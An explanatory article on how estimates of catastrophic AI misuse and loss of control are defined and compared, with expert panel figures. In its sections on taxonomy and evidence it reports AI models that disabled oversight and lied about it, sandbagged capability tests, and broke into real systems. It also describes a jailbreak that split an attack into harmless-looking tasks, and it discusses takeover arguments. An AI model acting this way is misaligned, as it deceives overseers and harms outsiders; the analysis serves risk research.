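# How likely is AI to be used to harm people? How estimates of catastrophic misuse are made and compared

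## What does a probability of catastrophic AI harm state?

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are probabilities that AI will cause, or help people cause, death or damage on a very large scale. Academic researchers, professional forecasters, AI companies and public commentators produce them. Some survey experts, some model a disaster step by step, and many rely on personal judgment alone. The two main dangers they cover are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose by using an AI system. Loss of control is harm that follows when AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can correct them in time. The border between the two is sometimes hard to draw. Individuals' estimates range from well under 1% to above 99%, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they are estimating the probability of different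 events.

To interpret a probability of catastrophic AI harm, a reader needs to know the event, the least harm that counts as that event (the severity threshold), the period within which it must happen (the horizon), the conditions assumed, and whose belief the number expresses.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, states all five with its figures. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert (the one in the middle when all the answers are put in order) gave a 5% probability that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period, provided that AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. The experts'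 median for the same event is 1% if progress is slow, and 10% if progress is rapid and the horizon is 2100. The summary "experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%" leaves out the threshold, the horizon and the condition, so nobody could check later whether the forecast came true.

### The event and the severity threshold

The definition of the event includes the role AI must play in it. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponization ranked lower. Misuse is only one of several routes to such an event, so the probability of the event is not the probability of misuse. Informal estimates such as p(doom), the probability a person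 gives to AI leading to an existential catastrophe, usually come without a defined event or time period.

Thresholds for catastrophe range from 50 deaths to the death of everyone on Earth, a factor of more than 100 million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold in the middle of that range. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. The top level of its five-point scale, "catastrophic", means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy.

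Legislators have fixed thresholds too, without attaching probabilities to them. They use them to settle which risks an AI developer must assess and report. The text of California's law, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

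- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition's clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without human oversight, so it seems to exclude misuse by a gang that used a model to help with a billion-dollar cyberattack and supervised the model throughout.

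Legislators have copied California's numbers and list of conduct into the current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Older accounts, such as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, give a threshold of 100 people, which comes from the original bill's definition of "critical harm". Lawmakers have since replaced that term with California's.

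OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, uses the term "severe harm" for an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For its legal duties, OpenAI uses a separate definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The higher threshold may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, shows that the company was still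 classifying new models under the existing framework.

| Threshold | What counts | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | An AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Death or serious injury, or property damage, from a single incident involving one of three kinds of model conduct | California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy |
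| More than 50 people or $1 billion | As in California | New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text |
| Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Death or grave injury, or economic damage | OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework |
| 100,000 deaths | An epidemic that people cause and that kills more than this number | Forecasters of biological risk |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | More than either amount, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | Saeri and colleagues |
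| A tenth of humanity | Over five years, more than one in ten of those living at the outset die | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Extinction | No human beings survive | Surveys on existential risk |

The word "catastrophic" refers to different levels of harm in different rows of this table. An accident that killed 60 people could meet California's definition, but on the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, 1 to 99 casualties count as "substantial", which is below both "severe" and "catastrophic". The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, would not meet a threshold of a tenth of humanity.

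Several thresholds can be met by either deaths or financial losses, but the ratio between the two varies enormously. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives $2 billion per death in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller event, $20 million per casualty in California and $100,000 per death in the Delphi study. Someone who answers the Delphi question with a financial crash in mind will reach the "catastrophic" threshold far sooner than someone thinking about a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm or pictured different routes to it, and that the levels for different harms may not match.

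When one person gives estimates for the same causes, time period and conditions, the probability cannot rise as the threshold for harm rises, because an event that causes human extinction also kills at least a tenth of humanity, and an event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than a million people.

### The horizon

Some forecasters give the risk per year and others give it for a whole period. The conversion is short. If the event has probability p of happening in any one year, the year passes without it with probability 1 − p. If the years are independent of one another, n years in a row pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the event happens at least once in n years is what remains:

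1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk is 0.3% a year, p is 0.003. Over 10 years the formula gives 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%. Over 75 years, roughly a lifetime, it gives 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%. Adding up 75 years of 0.3% gives 22.5%, which is too high because it counts futures with two such disasters twice. An annual risk of "three in a thousand" and a lifetime risk of "one in five" can therefore express the same opinion, and a writer can choose the first to reassure readers or the second to alarm them.

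The formula assumes that p is the same every year and that one year's outcome gives no information about the next. Neither assumption is safe for a technology that changes every few months. The institute's experts evidently did not expect a constant rate. Their median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, if progress is rapid, are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If these were one person's forecasts, they would imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year from 2050 to 2100. Extending the earlier rate to 2100 would therefore give a higher probability than the experts' 10%.

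### The conditions

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. For a catastrophe C and an assumption R, it equals the probability that both C and R happen, divided by the probability of R. The 5% and the 1% for 2050 are both conditional, each assuming one of the institute's scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant to human workers. Each number leaves out how likely its scenario is, so neither is a forecast of what will happen.

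An overall probability is the sum of the conditional probabilities, each weighted by the probability of its condition. Suppose someone accepts both medians, thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and for simplicity treats slow progress as the only alternative. Their overall probability of the catastrophe by 2050 is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. Someone else who accepts the same medians but thinks rapid progress is 90% likely gets 4.6%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is, not about how dangerous AI would be in either case.

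Some conditions concern how people respond to the danger. In one of their two scenarios, "business as usual", Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that governments and organizations keep up their existing practices and add no further AI-specific safeguards. A high estimate under that assumption is closer to a warning than a prediction, because the people who hear it may act. Several of the institute's forecasters similarly expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

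The assumption that matters most for misuse is the baseline risk, which is the estimated risk without the AI capability under discussion. People could build weapons and break into computers before modern AI existed, so the full probability of an attack overstates what AI adds. The addition is the difference between the risk with the capability and the baseline, and a multiple alone can mislead about its size. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the experts' median for 2030 more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%, yet adds less than one percentage point. For 2050 the multiple is only five, but the addition is four points. (The slow scenario is not a true baseline, since it still contains AI, and the institute itself describes the comparison as only a partial measure of the extra risk.)

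Lawmakers and companies have had to choose their own baselines. California's definition excludes the risk from information a model provides if the public can get it in much the same form from a source other than such a model. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets several criteria, including that the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

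### Whose belief it is

A probability of catastrophic AI harm is subjective. It expresses how confident a particular person is that the harm will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will). It can't be calculated from past frequencies when the event, such as advanced AI killing a tenth of humanity, has never happened. A forecaster's probabilities must still be consistent with one another, as in the rule about thresholds above. For ordinary events, others can also check them against results, since about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen. This second check is missing for unprecedented catastrophes, and Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Estimates also depend on who is asked. For the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion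 in damage, the public's median in the institute's survey was little more than half that of the experts.

A subjective probability can also mix two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance: a person who knows that a die is fair still cannot say how it will land, and no further study of the die will help. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Whether a malicious amateur could make a working biological weapon with today's AI is not random in the way a die is. There is a fact of the matter, and experiments could bring people closer to it. (Some theorists think a single number hides too much here and prefer a pair, called Belief and Plausibility, that marks how far the evidence reaches.)

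The distinction affects how risk accumulates over time. Suppose a forecaster reaches the figure of 0.3% a year indirectly. She is 90% sure that a certain kind of attack is impossible, and thinks that if it is possible, its probability is 3% a year. Her probability for the first year is therefore 0.1 × 3%, or 0.3%. Over 75 years, the attack has about a 90% chance of happening if it is possible, so her total is 0.1 × 90%, or about 9%. An independent risk of 0.3% each year would give about 20%. Her total is lower because the years are not independent for her, since each year without an attack is a little more evidence that it is impossible. Two people can therefore agree on next year's risk but differ by a factor of two on the risk over a lifetime.

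When the belief is that of a group, someone also has to combine many answers into one. A panel of five people might give the probability of some catastrophe as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 13.3%. Both are correct, but the mean is thirteen times the median. If the most worried member moves from 60% to 99%, the mean rises to about 21% and the median doesn't change. The median shows what a typical member thinks and keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it ignores how worried the most worried members are. If the fifth member is the only one who has studied the problem, the mean is the better warning.

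The gap between the mean and the median is especially wide when probabilities are low, because a single high answer can raise the mean far more than an answer near zero can lower it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its panel, and Saeri and colleagues report means for theirs. Even if both had asked the same question and received the same answers, one headline figure could be several times the other.

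## Where does misuse end and loss of control begin?

Anyone comparing the risks of misuse and loss of control must first decide which disasters count as which. The clear cases can be sorted by asking who intended the harm and whose failure allowed it. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, that is misuse, because a person intended the deaths and the developer's safeguards failed to stop that person. If an AI system that manages a company's servers copies itself to other machines and blocks every attempt to shut it down, that is loss of control, because no person intended it and the failure lies in how the developers trained and supervised the system.

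The questions are less helpful when many people share the blame, or when a disaster happens even though every person and machine did what they were supposed to. Researchers who classify AI risks put such cases in different categories.

### How researchers draw the line

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from the spread of AI through society. They put loss of control among the malfunctions, alongside everyday unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also write that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI, although the word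 "malfunction" suggests that nobody wanted this to happen. The person's intent would make this misuse, but the outcome is loss of control, and they discuss it under that heading.

Researchers at Google DeepMind sort by intent instead. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

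- misuse, in which a user intentionally has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent;
- mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, in which harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and a change to any one of them would not have prevented it.

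"Knowingly" has a technical meaning here and doesn't require awareness. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group is misaligned in this sense, even though it has no plan. If the reason lies in circumstances the system had no information about, the harm is a mistake, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a joke about death told to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

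Misalignment in this sense covers far more than loss of control, but it leaves out some kinds of loss of control. Shah and colleagues list the gradual kind, in which people hand more and more political and economic decisions to AI, under structural risks. They warn that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In one of their examples, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is both misuse and misalignment. Their definition of misuse requires the harm to go against the developer's intent, so it leaves out a developer that turns its own system on the public.

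The taxonomy behind the Delphi study comes from MIT, where researchers grouped most of the 1,725 risks they found in 74 earlier frameworks under 24 headings. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* arranges these headings in seven domains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is in the domain for malicious actors and misuse, while "dangerous capabilities" is in the domain for system safety and failures, together with misalignment. Saeri and colleagues distinguish the two headings by whether the harm requires a human to use AI as a weapon. If it does, it belongs under weapons and cyberattacks; if it could come about through any of misuse, misalignment or accident, it belongs under dangerous capabilities. They concede that a biological weapon made with AI assistance plausibly belongs under both. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the attacks people carry out with an AI system depend on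 the system's capabilities.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that dividing the risks into misuse and accidents is inadequate without a third, structural perspective. Both terms, they argue, direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They propose asking whether the danger would be much the same if that one person or engineer had acted differently. If so, the cause is structural, and looking for a culprit is less useful, just as it is less useful to ask what set off an avalanche than why the slope had become so steep. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped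 to turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war.

### Four cases

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of decision points. The operators had evaded the safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was helping a security firm with a defensive test. This was clearly misuse, because people intended the break-ins and the safeguards failed to stop them. How much of an attack is automated affects how many skilled accomplices the attacker needs, but it does not change who intended the harm. The case would be harder to classify if Claude had gone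 on to attack organizations that nobody had chosen.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are much harder to classify. During cybersecurity tests, people had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems on four occasions. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. This was not misuse, because nobody intended to harm outsiders. People had set up the tests wrongly and given the models false information, and under Shah and colleagues' rule, an output that goes wrong because the model lacks context is a mistake. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and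 had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The incidents also don't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, since Anthropic evidently could still stop the models. Forecasters can reasonably treat them either as an early warning of loss of control or as largely the result of a configuration error.

A war made more likely by AI is neither misuse nor loss of control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how one might start. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and come under pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The attack would be deliberate, but AI would not be the weapon, and the AI that tracked the submarines would have worked as its owners intended. Zwetsloot and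 Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

The last case is a small group that seizes power with obedient AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. Whoever it obeyed could also take control, openly, in secret, or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this misuse, since the group intends the outcome and can carry out its plan only if the AI does as it is told. The case is hard because the people responsible for the system still control it, yet everyone outside the group loses any say over their future, as they would if the AI itself took over.

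### What happens to the hard cases in an estimate

Applying three of the classifications to the four cases gives these results:

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Malicious use | Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Break-ins during tests | Malfunction | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment or dangerous capabilities |
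| War made likelier by AI | No section of its own | Structural risk | Competitive dynamics, or weapons and cyberattacks |
| Seizure of power with obedient AI | No section of its own | Misuse, unless the developer does it | Power centralization |

Where two headings overlap, a forecaster can count the same disaster twice. For any two events A and B, the probability that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

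In the Delphi study, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. If one person held both estimates, their probability of at least one such catastrophe could range from 21.5%, if every catastrophe under the first heading also counted under the second, to 42.5%, if none did. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, so nobody can calculate the probability of at least one catastrophe from their figures.

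Other disasters count as neither misuse nor misalignment. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because an AI developer can do little about them alone, and mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most of the severe ones. Those limits are sensible for a paper on technical remedies, but anyone who added misuse and misalignment together to get the total risk from AI would leave out the war in the third row.

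Changing a definition can also move a disaster from one category to another. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin counts as misuse any existential catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions about AI, including war, stable totalitarianism and the slow decay of institutions. An earlier survey of researchers had listed war, misuse and "other" as separate scenarios. Going by the medians, those three together received about 40% of the probability. Martin's definition puts nearly all of that 40% under misuse, even though the researchers' estimates are the same. "Misuse" may therefore mean a terrorist attack in one publication and a much wider range of catastrophes in another.

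One solution is to stop assigning each disaster to a single category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether it arises from humans, AI or both, and whether the AI succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful. The seizure of power would then count as intentional harm by humans and a highly capable AI, and no one would need to decide whether it was loss of control. Forecasters could first estimate the probability of an outcome, then divide it among causes using a rule that assigns each disaster to only one. The drawback is that seven dimensions, even with only two values each, make 128 combinations, more than any panel could work through.

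### Why the two risks call for different evidence and remedies

To estimate misuse, a forecaster needs to know how many people want to cause mass harm, what they could do without AI, how much AI adds, and how often safeguards stop them. Some of this can be observed. Criminologists and intelligence agencies study attackers, and developers can test whether a model has a dangerous capability or run trials that measure how much it helps a person with a difficult task. Shah and colleagues describe a safety argument from inability, in which a developer can use a model's failure on such tests to argue that it can't help much with the attack and so doesn't need costly safeguards.

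Loss of control has no population of known offenders to study. Bengio and colleagues divide the question into three parts: whether an AI system has the capabilities to undermine control, whether it has a propensity to use them that way, and whether its deployment gives it the opportunity, through access to critical systems and permission to act on them. The human user supplies the propensity in misuse, but in loss of control it has to come from the system, usually through flawed training. The evidence consists largely of laboratory experiments. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, which suggests that it had learned a different goal from the intended one. In another, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and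 then made false statements about it. It is uncertain how far such results apply to real deployments. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The 2026 break-ins came later and mostly add evidence about propensity outside a laboratory.

The rest of the argument is theoretical. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to acquire them at humanity's expense. Critics answer that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, and that disempowering humanity has drawbacks for the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that more resources are always useful for open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure.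 They consider the argument credible but don't claim to have established it. Estimates of misuse don't need such an argument, because it is already clear that some people want to kill.

The remedies differ as well. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, restrict its most capable models to vetted users, watch for suspicious accounts and protect the weights from theft. Against misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training and, in case that fails, limiting the AI's permissions and monitoring its actions as if it were an untrusted insider. Vetting customers doesn't address misalignment, because a misaligned system can cause harm even when its user is honest. Developers also can't rely on obedience to prevent misuse, since a perfectly obedient system would help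 a user who wanted to kill people.

Reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because anyone planning to seize power with AI needs AI that follows orders. Suppose very powerful AI has a 60% chance of being obedient. If it is, catastrophic misuse has a probability of 5%, and if it isn't, an AI takeover has a probability of 20%. Misuse then contributes 0.6 × 5%, or 3%, and takeover 0.4 × 20%, or 8%. If better training raises the chance of obedience to 90%, the risk of misuse rises to 4.5%, the risk of takeover falls to 2%, and the total drops from 11% to 6.5%. If the 5% and 20% were swapped, the same training would raise the total from 14% to 18.5%. A single figure for "AI risk" doesn't show this trade-off, which is the best reason to estimate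 the two risks separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off can in principle be avoided with alignment methods that don't add to misuse, and they look to measures such as limits on what AI systems can do and, above all, good governance.

### Why the division can mislead

The same capabilities make both catastrophic misuse and loss of control possible. An AI system that can break into networks, deceive people and copy itself to new machines is useful to a criminal, and could also use those abilities to escape its developer's control. A forecaster who learns that models have become much better at hacking therefore has reason to raise their estimates of both risks. Some defences also reduce both risks. Patching the software that runs a power grid, for example, helps protect it whether the intruder is a person or an AI system.

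The evidence about misuse and the evidence about loss of control also overlap more than they appear to. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. If that happened in a real safety test, the developer could wrongly conclude that its model was too weak to help a terrorist. An estimate of misuse that relies on such tests therefore assumes that the model is not misaligned in this way.

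Competition is the other common cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recall that a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Similar pressure could lead an AI developer to release a model before anyone had tested its safeguards against criminals or checked it for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

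Disasters caused by such haste are not deliberate, but someone is still to blame for them. One participant in an online discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* interprets it to mean that much of the existential risk may lie in negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The disagreement is partly about words, but the words affect what people do next. Calling a disaster an accident encourages engineers to repair the system, while calling it negligence encourages a court or a regulator to ask who released it.

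The distinction is still useful despite these objections, because a forecaster needs separate evidence on what attackers want and on what AI systems tend to do. But the objections do show that it is wrong to treat the two risks as unrelated, especially when judging a policy that acts on a shared cause. Suppose a reckless race between developers has a 50% chance of happening, and that catastrophic misuse and catastrophic loss of control each have a probability of 10% with a race and 2% without one. Suppose also that the two catastrophes are independent once it is known whether there is a race. Each risk is then 6% overall, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 11.5%. An agreement that prevented the race would lower the risk of misuse from 6% to 2%, so an analyst who looked only at misuse would credit it with a reduction of only four percentage points. But the probability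 of at least one catastrophe would fall by about 7.5 points, to about 4%.

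## What do expert panels say, and why do their figures differ?

Two expert panels published forecasts of large-scale AI harm in 2026, and their figures appear to contradict each other. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, experts gave a 21% probability that weapons and cyberattacks alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than 1 million deaths or comparable harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply a probability of only about 15% by 2031 for an AI-driven event of any kind that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute's event should be more likely, since killing 50 people is much easier than killing a million. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, though the panels also contain different kinds of people.

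### The Delphi study

Members of the Delphi panel needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues recruited them by emailing people in their own database, asking participants to suggest colleagues, approaching people through professional networks, and letting anyone apply through an open form. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, but mostly from Europe and North America. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI.

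From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who gave these levels 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points, for example, would be estimating a 10% probability of catastrophe. The published figure for each risk is the mean number of points its raters gave to "catastrophic".

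The experts gave their first answers in September 2025, looking ahead to September 2030. In October and again in November, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's answers, with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and invited them to revise their own answers. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds. This procedure lets people correct misunderstandings, and anonymity makes it harder for famous members to sway the rest. But it can't supply missing evidence, and a panel can converge on a wrong answer.

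The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. Besides deaths and financial losses, an outcome could count as catastrophic if several countries lost power, a continent's environment was devastated, or a total surveillance state emerged. On the financial scale, "severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cost more than that each year.

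For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.0% under "business as usual", with a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. The researchers calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the answers and seeing how much the mean varies. The interval shows how much the figure depends on which experts happened to take part, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. Only 84 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in this risk, though press reports usually attribute the figure to all 272.

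The experts also gave estimates for a second scenario, in which governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In this scenario, the probability for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario's description short to avoid steering the experts, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert thought new kinds of attack would still cause catastrophic damage even if defenders had the same AI as attackers, but expected societies to recover, much as earthquake-prone regions learn to rebuild.

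When all 272 experts named the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, which was also the most common choice. But the panel gave almost every risk a high probability. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual, and none less than 5% even with mitigations.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their survey. Their experts are specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Each person rated their own field, where their concern may be greatest. Small changes to the severity scale could also have pushed some risks above or below 10%. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially those with no historical frequency to start from. The researchers add that the panel's figures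 are broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a loose standard, since 21% and 3% would meet it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that this design lets researchers track how each person's views change, which may help them separate real updates from noise and identify the people who respond best to new evidence.

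In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked when the event would happen if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two answers gives a probability for each date:

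0.25 × 62% = 15.5% by 2031, and 0.5 × 62% = 31% by 2035

For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 17.5% and 35%. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians is not necessarily the median of the forecasters' individual products.

Misuse accounts for only part of the 15.5%, because the causes the forecasters considered most likely included unintended errors in critical infrastructure as well as cyberattacks. Their ranking of the causes does not show how large the share due to misuse is.

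The probabilities are far lower for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute published the figures for its slow and rapid scenarios with the survey results. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures that don't assume a scenario.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
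| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, if progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so closely tied to other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers serious in their own right.

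The institute has since asked four AI models similar questions. In September 2026 their median forecasts were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure was three times the experts'. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, which is some reason to take the models' forecasts seriously, though it is weaker evidence for unprecedented catastrophes than for ordinary events. The models may also have been exposed to the experts' published forecasts, in which case their forecasts would not be an independent check.

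LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime come closest to measuring how much AI adds to misuse. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. With slow AI progress, the median expert expected reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the forecast was $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of how much more these deliberate crimes would cost per year if AI progressed rapidly rather than slowly. Many respondents expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalized messages to make fraud more common, and those with the highest forecasts thought that old software and human habits would leave defenders at a disadvantage. But the total combines many separate crimes, and losses could reach $70 billion without any single event being a catastrophe.

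### Do losses add up?

Both panels set their financial threshold at $100 billion, so the contradiction can't be resolved by the explanation alone that the Delphi experts were thinking of money rather than deaths. A single cyberattack that did $150 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe for one panel and as a harm event for the other. The institute's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower than the Delphi panel's. For single events that meet either panel's threshold for deaths or money, the institute's probability should therefore be at least as high as the Delphi panel's.

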